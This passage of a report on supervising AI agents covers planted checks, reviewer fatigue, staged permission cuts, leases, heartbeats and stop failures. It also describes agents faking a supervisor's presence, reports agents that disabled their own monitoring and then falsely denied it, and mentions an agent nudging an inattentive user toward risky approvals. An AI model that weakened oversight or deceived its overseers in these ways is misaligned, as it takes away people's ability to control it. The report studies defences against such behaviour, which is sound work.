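Questions also take time. If each takes 30 seconds, 50 a day add up to 25 minutes, and supervisors may start looking for the quickest way to get the answer. Questions are better suited to a few consequential actions that justify half a minute of checking than to every file the agent edits.

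### Planting a mistake

A planted check is a known error that software inserts to see whether the supervisor notices it, and it tests more than whether someone has read a prompt. Airports use the same idea in threat image projection, where the system adds a prerecorded image of a threat to the X-ray images of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of bags. The security officers who check these images hardly ever see a real weapon or bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

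The screener gets immediate feedback. According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a message appears when the screener detects the planted item, fails to detect it within a set time, or raises an alarm when no item was planted. Planted images therefore make threats seem less rare to screeners and give screeners feedback on their performance, which real threats hardly ever would.

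Projected threat images also give the airport a detection rate for each screener. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require threat image projection and that it is also used to identify officers whose detection is inadequate.

This wide use shows that planted checks are practical. It is weaker evidence that they help people find real threats, because an airport can count the planted guns a screener missed but not the real ones. Regulators also don't rely on planted images alone. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which also notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time.

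Software could do something similar for an agent by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless request with a dangerous one that it will never carry out. Anthropic's test of professional testers worked this way. If the supervisor refuses, the software explains that it was a check and shows the real request. If the supervisor approves, nothing dangerous runs, and the software can respond to the missed check.

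The right response to a planted check's result depends on how much one result reveals about the supervisor's attention. In the invented example used earlier to compare signals, the supervisor was attentive in 700 of 1,000 periods and clicking from habit in 150. Suppose each of these 850 periods contains one planted check, which attentive supervisors catch 80% of the time and habitual clickers 5% of the time.

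Attentive supervisors would then catch 560 checks and habitual clickers 7.5, so about 99% of catches would come from someone attentive. Misses are much harder to interpret, because 140 would come from attentive supervisors and 142.5 from habitual clickers. Cutting permissions after a single miss would therefore be wrong about half the time. A second check soon after a miss would help tell the two groups apart.

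Judging a particular person takes longer. If the pass mark is seven out of ten planted checks, someone who usually catches 80% of them will fail about 12% of the time, and someone who usually catches 40% will pass about 5% of the time. If 2% of requests are planted, it takes about 500 requests to reach ten checks. An employee who watches agents all day might see that many in a few days, but someone who approves ten requests each working day would need about ten weeks.

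Planted checks also take work to produce. Someone has to write realistic mistakes, keep them separate from the real record of what the agent did, and make sure none of them can run. Each check takes up time the supervisor could have spent on a real request.

If the checks follow a pattern, supervisors will learn it. They may notice the timing, as the Tesla drivers did with reminders, or what the checks look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that planted X-ray images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios, which could make them less effective. Similarly, if planted commands refer to folders the agent has never used, a supervisor could catch every one by spotting the odd folder name while missing real errors in familiar folders.

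Supervisors may also come to look mainly for the kinds of mistakes that the checks reward them for catching. If every planted mistake is an attempted deletion, they get practice and feedback on spotting deletions but none on spotting a payment to the wrong account. A better set of planted mistakes would draw on the agent's own past errors, including subtle ones.

But people often disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people, but people would probably also disagree about borderline mistakes planted to test a supervisor.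 Obvious mistakes give clearer results but don't show whether the supervisor would catch subtle ones.

Supervisors may also resent checks that seem designed to catch them out, especially if a manager sees the scores. Telling them in advance that the software will plant mistakes, explaining each one immediately and keeping the results out of performance reviews should reduce the resentment. But an employer can't easily promise to keep the results out of reviews if it is using the checks to find out who is supervising badly.

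### When more checks make supervision worse

Every question and every planted check is one more thing for the supervisor to review. Turan built a simple model of what happens when reviewing wears people down. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of catching a dangerous action when it comes up as the *n*th review:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before getting tired. They catch every dangerous action up to that point. After it, each review lowers the chance of catching the next one by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 0.5 at the 50th review and 0.2 from the 65th onward.

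Turan applied the model to the same 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. When more actions go to the reviewer, fewer dangerous ones run automatically, but the reviewer gets more tired and misses more of them.

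| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, showing the reviewer every action gave a worse result than leaving out about a third of them. The percentages that got through are high partly because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and most agents propose a far smaller share of dangerous ones.

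A simpler calculation with the same formula shows how much filtering could help. Suppose one dangerous action is equally likely to come at any point among 100 requests. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has about a 56% chance of catching it. If the software removes 50 harmless requests and keeps the dangerous one, the chance rises to 87%. Even a filter that let the dangerous action run unseen up to 36% of the time would do no worse than showing the reviewer all 100 requests.

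An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that sent 26% of routine actions did not let it through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

Turan assumed this curve, including its capacity, rate of decline and minimum, rather than measuring it, and says that the harm from extra reviews follows from this assumption. The paper proposes a study with real reviewers as the next step. The model overrates fresh reviewers by assuming they catch everything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Those testers also did worse in longer sessions, which is at least consistent with the direction of Turan's curve.

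The formula also leaves out anything that might restore attention. Breaks and short interruptions helped people in the vigilance experiments, and a planted check might also help by reminding a supervisor that dangerous requests do come up. So we can't use the formula to predict whether one more planted check would tire supervisors or make them more alert. Until someone measures this, replacing some routine requests with stronger checks would be safer than adding the checks to the existing requests.

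### Supervisors who would rather leave

Questions and planted checks can also expose a supervisor who has left an object or a simple script to keep the computer active, because neither can respond correctly. But someone determined to leave could set up a more capable program to answer, and harder checks would give them a reason to improve it.

Penalties deter faked presence only up to a point. Tesla's one-week suspension discourages drivers from ignoring warnings, but a supervisor who expects the system to cut the agent's permissions by mistake, and to be penalized each time, has more reason to find a way around the check. A company can forbid substitutes for a supervisor's presence, as it forbids sharing passwords, but it should also ask why its employees want them.

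Supervisors who fake their presence will often do so because they have other work and don't think the agent needs watching. A button marked "I'm stepping away" could let them leave openly. The agent would keep reading and drafting but hold back payments and messages until the supervisor returned. If leaving openly only delays the risky steps, supervisors have much less to gain from pretending to be there. Someone who needs those steps done overnight will still be tempted to pretend, so the company has to decide openly whether the steps may run without a supervisor.

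### Keeping the agent away from the signal

Many agents can operate a computer much as a person does, so they can make an absent user seem present without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent works on its user's desktop, where a program cuts the agent's permissions after ten minutes without mouse or keyboard input. If the program counts every click, the agent restarts the timer each time it uses the mouse. And if the user has told the agent to deal with any dialog boxes that get in its way, it may click "I'm still here" just as it would dismiss an advertisement.

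The presence signal must travel through a channel the agent cannot write to. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

The channel includes everything between the supervisor's hand and the decision to keep or cut permissions. An agent that can't press the button might still change the file that sets the timer's length, stop the program that counts the minutes or alter the record of the last response. For each part, a designer has to check whether the agent could change it with its current tools and accounts. Any part it could change belongs somewhere else, such as on a separate server that the agent's account can't modify.

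How easily an agent can fake its supervisor's presence depends largely on where it runs. If it works in a browser on a remote computer, its clicks happen there and needn't count as activity on the supervisor's machine. On a shared desktop, the software would have to tell physical input from input generated by another program, which is hard to guarantee when the agent has the same access as its user. A confirmation on the supervisor's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't control the phone.

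Some checks also work only if the agent can't read certain information. If the software emails the supervisor a code to type in, an agent with access to the inbox can read the code and enter it. The answers to questions about an action and the list of planted checks must be hidden from the agent too. Otherwise it could answer the questions itself, or warn the supervisor, perhaps trying to be helpful, that the next request is a test.

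A new tool can give the agent access to confirmations it couldn't reach before. For example, the agent may be able to answer a phone confirmation once the user lets it handle text messages and notifications. The designer therefore has to check again which confirmations the agent can reach whenever it gains a tool or an account. The same check should cover other programs that act for the supervisor, including a second agent that the supervisor has asked to clear routine approvals.

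A separate channel can prove that the agent didn't press the button, but the supervisor may still have pressed it from habit. The agent can also influence the response without touching the channel, because supervisors usually decide based on what it tells them. An agent that describes a bulk deletion as "tidying up old records" may get sincere approval from a supervisor who read every word. Separate software should therefore read the recipient, the amount or the number of records affected from the pending action and show it in the confirmation.

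## Deciding what to withdraw and making the withdrawal hold

Making the agent ask before it acts gives more work to a supervisor who has just stopped paying attention. If the supervisor has left the room, the agent stalls at the first question. If the supervisor is at the desk but tired, they approve the extra requests without properly checking them. The agent then does what it would have done anyway, but with a record of human approval.

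*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have, from most to least involved. The last two columns add what a lapse in attention would do in each role.

| User's role | What the agent needs from the user | If the user is absent | If the user clicks from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | Little happens | The user accepts suggestions unread |
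| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The agent finishes its own share | Errors in that share go unnoticed |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | The agent waits or guesses | Careless answers steer the work |
| Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Work stops at the first sign-off | Consequential actions go ahead |
| Observer | Nothing, though the user has an emergency off-switch | The agent carries on | The agent carries on |

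When a user stops paying attention, the agent should need less from them. Making it ask before every action would instead give the user more to do, by turning them from an observer into an approver. But treating the user as an observer would leave the agent free to do anything.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treat it as separate from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. They don't apply this distinction to lapses in supervision, but it suggests that a better way to shrink permissions is to remove the dangerous tools and let the agent work alone with the rest.

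Withholding a tool stops far more dangerous commands than asking for approval if the supervisor approves prompts out of habit. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, asking about every command would stop one dangerous command in 20, while withholding the tool would stop all 20 until the supervisor returned.

More agents make the problem worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can occur when many agents work together. If 50 agents each take 12 actions a minute and all start asking permission for each one, their supervisor gets 600 requests a minute.

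A single question can still be useful as a warning before a permission is withdrawn, because an attentive supervisor can answer it and keep working. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping". They also ask how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. If the supervisor can't restore a withdrawn tool with a click alone, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly asking for it.

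### What to withdraw first

The first permissions to withdraw should be those for actions whose harm the supervisor couldn't undo on returning, such as sending messages, making payments, deleting records and publishing. Actions that reach other people belong in this group even when the agent could reverse them. A shop can quickly correct a wrong price on its website, but customers may already have ordered at that price.

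The next permission to withdraw is for all other changes to anything people use. A supervisor can undo one edit easily, but edits build on each other. If an agent renames a column in a database and then changes 30 files to match, undoing the first step means undoing the rest.

Permission to read can be withdrawn last, because reading lets the agent keep doing useful work at little risk. The agent may still open private records or take in text that an attacker has planted. It can also send information out when it fetches a web page, by including data in the address. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way of adjusting an agent's authority as conditions change, and it makes permission to read depend on whether the reading discloses information or uses up resources. Because fetching a page can disclose information, a designer should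 treat open web access as outward-facing and withdraw it early.

A cut can also lower a limit instead of removing a permission. An agent that pays bills might keep the right to pay known suppliers up to $50 per payment, so that a lapse in supervision doesn't delay routine payments. It would also need a limit on total spending, or it could make 200 payments of $50.

When the agent reaches a step it is no longer allowed to take, it can put the decision in a queue and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The queue needs a limit, because a supervisor who comes back to 40 waiting decisions will probably approve many of them out of habit. And if the agent has spent three hours on work that assumes the first decision will be approved, saying no could mean throwing that work away. So the agent should stop when the queue is full or when all the remaining work depends on an answer.

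Withdrawing permissions in stages takes more effort than stopping everything, because someone has to classify every action and will get some wrong. It makes more sense for long tasks with a lot of safe work. It isn't worth the effort for an agent that is only paying one invoice, since little useful work remains once it can't pay.

### A coding agent after 5, 15 and 60 minutes

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers add delivery instructions to their orders. The agent has to write code and add a column to the live database that holds customers' orders. It can also release code to the website and post in the team's chat. It takes 12 actions a minute. Deleting live data always needs separate approval, even when the developer is paying attention.

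| Time without supervision | What the agent may still do | What it has just lost | What waits for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Edit its own copy of the project, run tests, read the live database | Changing the live database, releasing code, posting messages, opening outside websites | The command that adds the column |
| 15 minutes | Read the project and the live database, try out changes in a disposable copy | Editing the project | A list of proposed edits |
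| 60 minutes | Finish a test that is already running on invented data, save a summary | Reading the project and the live database, starting anything new | The summary and the earlier items |

In the worst case, the agent could take 720 actions during an hour's lapse, but only the first 60 could change the live database and only the first 180 could change the project. A developer who returned after 12 minutes might find the code finished and tested, with one database command waiting. The code would be unfinished if the agent had stopped completely after five minutes, or if it had started asking for approval before every action and was still waiting at its next edit.

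The times are only examples. A team whose database handles payments might withdraw write access after one minute, while a team working with test data might never withdraw it.

The cut has to apply to the agent's access, not just its list of tools. If the agent can use a command line and the database password is in a project file, removing its database tool doesn't cut off its access, because it can still connect with the password. At five minutes, the database server should make the agent's account read-only. The agent must not be able to get around this by using another account, such as the developer's.

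### Choosing a safe state in advance

Stopping an agent at an arbitrary moment can do more damage than letting it work for another minute. Suppose it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, copying each one and then deleting the original. If it loses access after 6,000, each database holds only part of the list, and a program that reads just one of them will miss thousands of customers.

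The designer can avoid this by having the agent copy everything first and leave the originals alone. A person can then check the copy before the website switches to it. Within a single database, the agent can group its changes into a transaction, so that the database undoes all of them if the agent loses access before finishing. But a transaction can't recall an email the agent has already sent, and an ordinary one doesn't cover two separate systems.

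If the agent has to move the records in stages, it could move them in batches of 500 and treat the end of each batch as a safe state. An agent that loses its permissions during the 13th batch could finish that batch but not start the 14th. This exception should cover only the records in that batch. It also needs a time limit, after which the database undoes the batch, because otherwise a stuck agent could keep its access indefinitely.

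A drone that loses its radio link in flight can't just stop working. Drones commonly hover, land or fly back to where they took off, and the operator can often choose which before the flight. Hovering is safe for a while but drains the battery. Landing on the spot is a bad idea over water, and flying home is safe only if the drone stays above any trees or buildings on the way. The best fallback can therefore change during a task.

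UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on suitable roads without the driver watching, as long as the driver can take over when asked. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk maneuver", normally starting at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. In the basic version, it stays in its lane and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h would take about nine seconds and 163 meters. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, but less than one that keeps driving with nobody able to take over. An agent's safe state may similarly be the least bad option, such as showing customers a maintenance page while half of a website is out of date.

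Financial exchanges have a partial version of this safeguard. Under "cancel on disconnect" rules, an exchange cancels a trading firm's outstanding orders if the connection to the firm's computer drops. This prevents orders that nobody is managing from going through later, but trades already made still stand. If a trading program has bought 1,000 shares and placed an order to sell them if the price falls too far, canceling that order leaves the firm owning the shares without protection against a further fall. Withdrawing an agent's permissions can similarly leave its commitments unfinished. For example, an agent that loses its permissions after booking a flight but before booking a hotel leaves its user with nowhere to stay.

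Someone therefore has to choose a safe state for each task before the agent begins. The fallback plan should specify which steps the agent may finish, what will remain open and whom to tell. Where possible, separate software should carry it out, because the agent may have caused the problem. For example, a database can undo an unfinished transaction and an exchange can cancel an order without the agent's help.

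The plan may also show that a step shouldn't begin yet. If a step takes 40 minutes to reach a safe state but the agent would lose the necessary permission after five, the software should ask the supervisor to stay before starting the step. If the supervisor can't stay, the step should wait.

### Why a stop command isn't enough

Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably enforce a cut in its permissions. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, tested an agent that had received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only guardrails were inside the agent's own software, it made 20 tool calls after losing its authority. When the tools themselves checked its credentials, all ten of its attempts to continue failed.

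The software that runs the agent can also fail to stop it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents, and none reliably prevented further actions. Five let a developer require approval before an action, but the approval request paused only that action, and another one started in the same step could still go ahead. For example, a person could reject an email while a payment went out. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported that the task was canceled or had timed out.

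Khan demonstrated these failures with small programs built for the purpose, so the demonstrations don't measure how often the failures happen. When real AI models ran the frameworks in a further experiment, unapproved actions got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic customer-service tasks, though, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. A designer shouldn't rely on models working this way, since a new one might not.

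Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it takes effect. In tests, the gate blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if there is no way around it, such as a database password in the project's files.

Even a gate can miss work that has already moved elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside service. Its controller then cancels the task, withdraws the agent's original credential and sees that the program has ended. The task looks finished, but a program on another computer can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

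In Zhu and Wang's small set of constructed tests, neither canceling the task nor withdrawing authority centrally stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service that would carry it out also refused the old authority. Their system can report work as stopped, not stopped, or unknown, and it never treats a lack of news as proof that the work has stopped. A supervisor's screen should also show "unknown" when the system can't tell, because "stopped" would discourage the supervisor from checking.

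### Leases and heartbeats

A withdrawal that depends on a message fails if the message doesn't arrive. A lease, which is a permission that expires unless something renews it, avoids this problem. If the network fails or the program that monitors the supervisor crashes, the renewals stop and the agent loses the permission.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a similar arrangement in which an agent's credential covers only what one task needs and lasts five minutes by default. On longer tasks, the agent can renew it a limited number of times, with the same or narrower permissions. For permissions tied to the supervisor's attention, renewal should also depend on the supervisor, because an agent that can renew its own credential at any time would keep its permissions throughout a lapse in attention.

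It is better to give the coding agent short leases that the monitoring program keeps renewing while each permission should stand. The program can then stop renewing them as soon as the developer locks the screen. A designer could instead use three leases, lasting 5, 15 and 60 minutes, and renew all of them whenever the developer responds. These would also expire without a revocation command, but if the developer locked the screen one minute after a renewal, the 5-minute lease would still let the agent change the live database for another four minutes.

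The agent's activity can continue beyond the end of the lease. Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds and the program renews it just before deciding to cut. The server that checks it has a clock running two seconds behind, so it accepts commands for up to 62 seconds. If the agent starts a 30-second command at the last moment, the command finishes 92 seconds after the renewal:

60 seconds (lease) + 2 seconds (clock error) + 30 seconds (longest command) = 92 seconds

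This is the "time to cut" in the exposure formula, so it is added to the timer and the warning. At 12 actions a minute, the agent could start about 12 more actions in those 62 seconds. A 20-second lease would reduce the total to 52 seconds. The server could instead keep the 60-second lease but refuse any command that might not finish before the lease expires, for a total of 62 seconds. The lease would then have to be longer than the longest command, or that command could never run.

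Stopping a running command when the lease ends would also save time, but only if the command is safe to interrupt. Otherwise the designer has to accept the extra 30 seconds or break it into smaller commands.

Deochake applies the same idea to agents that create sub-agents. At regular intervals, the parent agent issues a heartbeat, which is a signed, timestamped message. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to each request. The service receiving the request checks the heartbeat's signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, so it doesn't need to contact a central server. If the parent shuts down, the heartbeats stop and its sub-agents soon lose access. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a maximum age of 30 seconds and a clock error of one second, they lose it within 41 seconds.

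In one experiment, Deochake shut down a parent agent while five sub-agents were working. With ordinary hour-long credentials, the sub-agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their credentials would have worked for another 59 minutes. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. The sub-agents made roughly four calls a second in both cases, so the whole improvement came from cutting them off sooner. Hour-long credentials are also a weak baseline, because five-minute ones would have stopped the sub-agents much earlier, though not as early as heartbeats did.

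Short time limits can also cut permissions by mistake when the network is unreliable. In Deochake's simulation, with one heartbeat in ten lost, services wrongly refused 1.11% of requests when heartbeats expired after 10 seconds and 0.15% when they expired after 30 seconds.

However, a heartbeat shows only that the parent process is alive. A parent agent could issue heartbeats all night with nobody watching, and every sub-agent would keep its access. Deochake's system assumes that a person or a monitoring program will notice a problem and shut the parent down. To make heartbeats depend on attention, the designer has to have a separate program issue them only while its signals suggest that someone is supervising. The heartbeats would then be only as reliable as those signals.

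OpenAI uses a central system called Control Room to stop models in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to temporarily stored permission checks. Each time a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, but it may reuse a recent "yes" for a while. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

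An agent taking 12 actions a minute can take seven in 35 seconds. Cutting off the model prevents its next decision, but a command the agent has already started can still finish, and a message waiting in another company's queue can still be delivered. Control Room responds to concerns about the model's behavior, but a supervisor's lapse in attention could trigger the same kind of halt.

### Actions authorized before the cut

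A queue can hold actions that were authorized when the agent submitted them. Suppose a supervisor approves deleting 40 inactive customer accounts and then goes home. The deletion waits in a queue for three hours, and two of the customers log in during that time. If the program that handles the queue checks only for approval, it will delete those two accounts too.

Shajari deals with old approvals by numbering each version of the agent's authority. Every action carries the number that was current when it was authorized. When the agent's authority changes, the number goes up, and a gate rejects any action with an old number. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets authorization for an order under version 41. While the order is queued, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The gate then refuses the order, and the agent has to request authorization again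 under the new limit. Similarly, the deletion of the 40 accounts would become a request again, which the supervisor could review on returning.

The version number is part of a larger scheme in which a person or organization first sets the most that an agent may ever do. Software then works out how much of that the current evidence supports, and separate policies use the result to determine what the agent may do. Valid evidence can stop applying when conditions change. A trading agent's good results in calm markets, for instance, are weak evidence of how it will do in a crash, so its authority may shrink even though the agent hasn't changed. A supervisor's lapse in attention would fit this scheme well, because tests of an agent under close supervision may not justify the same permissions without that supervision.

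Shajari tested the scheme only on trading, with a simulated broker. When the market changed to a type that the evidence didn't cover, the largest order the agent could handle fell from $10,000 to $1,000. The agent also lost the right to trade with real money and could only propose orders for a person to approve. It regained its authority when the market changed back. In another test, the gate rejected an order from an earlier version before it reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's color theme didn't change the version number, so it didn't void anything.

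These tests show that the software follows its rules when given the right information, but not how well the scheme would respond to a lapse in the supervisor's attention. The researcher set the market conditions directly, whereas a program has to infer attention from signals that are often wrong. Shajari also says that reducing authority because of evidence about the agent's behavior "was not experimentally evaluated", and the tests didn't use evidence about the supervisor's behavior either. After the market changed, the scheme required a person's approval, which would bring back the original problem if that person had stopped paying attention.

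Shajari's prototype has a single version number for everything an agent may do. In the coding example, withdrawing write access to the live database after five minutes would also void a harmless test waiting to run, and the agent would have to request the test again. Separate numbers for different kinds of action would avoid this, but Shajari leaves them for future work.

Where the software checks the number also matters. If a gate approves an email and the mail server sends it ten seconds later, cutting the agent's permission in between won't stop the email. A database can close this gap by checking the version as part of the change itself. Shajari tested only a gate in front of the simulated broker and says the tests don't rule out a change in authority just after the check. If an outside service can't check the version, the designer should keep the action on the company's side of the gate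 for as long as possible.

### Sub-agents and copies

A cut in permissions has to reach every sub-agent working for the agent. Otherwise the main agent might lose access to the live database while a sub-agent it created earlier keeps changing records. Deochake tested this with 49 agents arranged in four levels. After the top agent shut down, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

Cutting off every sub-agent completely can go too far. Suppose one sub-agent works for two employees, Ana and Ben, and only Ana has stopped supervising. It should lose the authority that came from Ana and keep the authority that came from Ben. *VERA* (2026), a paper on withdrawing authority that agents have passed on to one another, requires that a sub-agent stay active while it has another valid source of authority and lose access once it has none, even if it runs at a different company. Zhu and Wang add that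 still having Ben's authority doesn't entitle the sub-agent to finish Ana's work. Each piece of work therefore needs a record of whose authority it depends on.

An agent can also multiply its allowance by copying itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and then creates two new versions of itself. If each version inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200. Similarly, an agent allowed 20 unsupervised actions between its supervisor's responses could create five copies that take 100 actions in total, with each copy staying within its limit. All the copies should therefore share one allowance.

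Restoring an old version of an agent can also restore its old permissions. If a developer goes back to yesterday's copy after a crash, that copy may still hold credentials issued when someone was supervising. Zhu and Wang propose treating the restored copy as a new agent. It can have the same code, but it needs a fresh grant of authority and doesn't get back any budget the earlier version already spent.

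## Giving permissions back

A supervisor who returns after a lapse needs a way to restore the agent's permissions. A single click, as in Operator, may not be enough if the supervisor doesn't know what the agent did in the meantime or is about to lose focus again. A designer needs to know whether reducing the agent's permissions makes people supervise better afterwards or only limits the damage while they aren't paying attention.

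### Handing the work back

The closest evidence comes from flight simulator experiments in which the automation temporarily gave a task back to the person. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same tasks as in the complacency experiment. For three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel while backing up an automated routine that watched the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then returned them to the automation. A second group did this only if they had been missing too many failures, and a control group never did.

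Conference papers collected by Morrison (1993) in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* give early figures for 18 non-pilots in three groups. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures. Two groups then handled the gauges manually before returning them to the automation. In the next ten minutes, those two groups caught about 60% of failures, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. Experienced pilots caught more failures to begin with, and they also improved after working manually.

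The improvement faded over the rest of the experiment. In another experiment, people took over the gauges once in each of the second and third sessions, and their detection rate stayed above its original level. But even right after working manually, participants missed about four in ten failures.

The study had 18 people in three groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The control group also had no change of activity mid-session, so the improvement may have come partly from the interruption. Mackworth's clock watchers recovered after a break from watching. The results also provide little evidence about whether singling out inattentive people is worthwhile. People in the second group had to take over if they had caught fewer than 57% of failures, and the average was about 35%, so most of them presumably had to.

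Switching control too often may hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants could hand the steering to the automation for two minutes at a time. In other sessions, the computer imposed a schedule copied from another participant. In a preliminary analysis, performance got worse as the number of switches rose, though the decline seemed smaller when participants controlled the switches themselves.

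### Switching on a brain signal

NASA researchers tried to time the switches by measuring how engaged the person was. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, recorded the brain's electrical activity and tested several formulas for turning it into an index. The best was:

engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

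Alpha, beta and theta are frequency bands in the recording. Beta activity tends to rise when people are alert, and theta activity when their attention is low. When the index fell, the person had to take over a task, and when it rose, the automation took the task back. The researchers also ran this loop in reverse. If the index measured engagement, the normal loop should keep correcting itself, while the reversed loop should push people toward either extreme.

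The formula passed that test, but the test evaluated the index, not anyone's performance. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, notes that Pope and colleagues had only six participants and reported no data other than how the system switched. Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 people and a steering task, though technical problems limited the steering comparison to 18 of them. The average steering error was 11.07 with the normal loop, about 8% lower than the 12.03 with the reversed loop. A reversed loop takes work away from people just as they disengage, so the gap may reflect harm from the reversed loop more than any benefit from the normal one.

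Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. For half of their participants, brain activity controlled when the steering switched between manual and automatic. Each of the others got the same switches as someone in the first half, regardless of their own brain activity. Among the 36 people in the analysis, the two groups did not differ significantly in steering, fuel management, catching failures or workload. People with complacent attitudes toward automation recalled the instrument readings better when their own brain activity controlled the switching, but this is one positive result among several comparisons, so it needs replication.

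The index was also noisy. In Freeman's experiment, the normal loop should have kept brain activity within a narrow range, but beta and theta varied about as much in its automatic periods as in the reversed loop's manual ones. Bailey and colleagues averaged the index over 20 seconds and discarded stretches with electrical interference, yet the automation stayed on for only ten seconds at a time on average. Some of that switching was by design, because the loop works by correcting itself often. But an agent that lost and regained its permissions every few seconds would struggle to complete a payment, and few office workers would wear electrodes and conductive gel to supervise one.

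The wider research on changing the level of automation as conditions change is mixed. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite an experiment in which these changes helped only when the workload was very low or very high, and made performance worse in between. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. A 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also titled *Adaptive automation*, found that adaptive automation generally improved performance. The review found positive but limited evidence that it helps operators recognize when automation has failed, which is the benefit that matters most for supervising an agent.

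### A paused agent may leave nothing to do

In the simulator experiments, people who took over the gauges spent ten minutes reading them and finding malfunctions, which is good practice for noticing when the automation misses one. But when an agent loses permission to send email, the emails wait, and the supervisor comes back without having had any practice.

*Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* raises a similar doubt about NASA's brain-signal loop. It points out that steering keeps the hands moving, so the loop might work differently for people who only watch.

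A designer could try to recreate the benefit by having the returning supervisor do a little of the agent's work. If the agent matches invoices to orders, the supervisor could match the next five by hand before the agent resumes. They would see what today's orders look like and perhaps notice that a supplier has changed its prices. This seems worth trying, but it goes well beyond the evidence. It would also take a lot of the supervisor's time to keep up. In the experiment with two spells of manual work, each took ten minutes of a 30-minute session, and a supervisor who did a third of the agent's work would have little reason to use the agent. Manual work also doesn't help if the supervisor can't do it, for instance when the agent writes code in a language they don't know.

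So the main reason to cut an agent's permissions should be to prevent harm while its supervisor isn't paying attention. Better supervision afterwards would be a bonus, but an ordinary pause may not produce it.

### Back, but not ready

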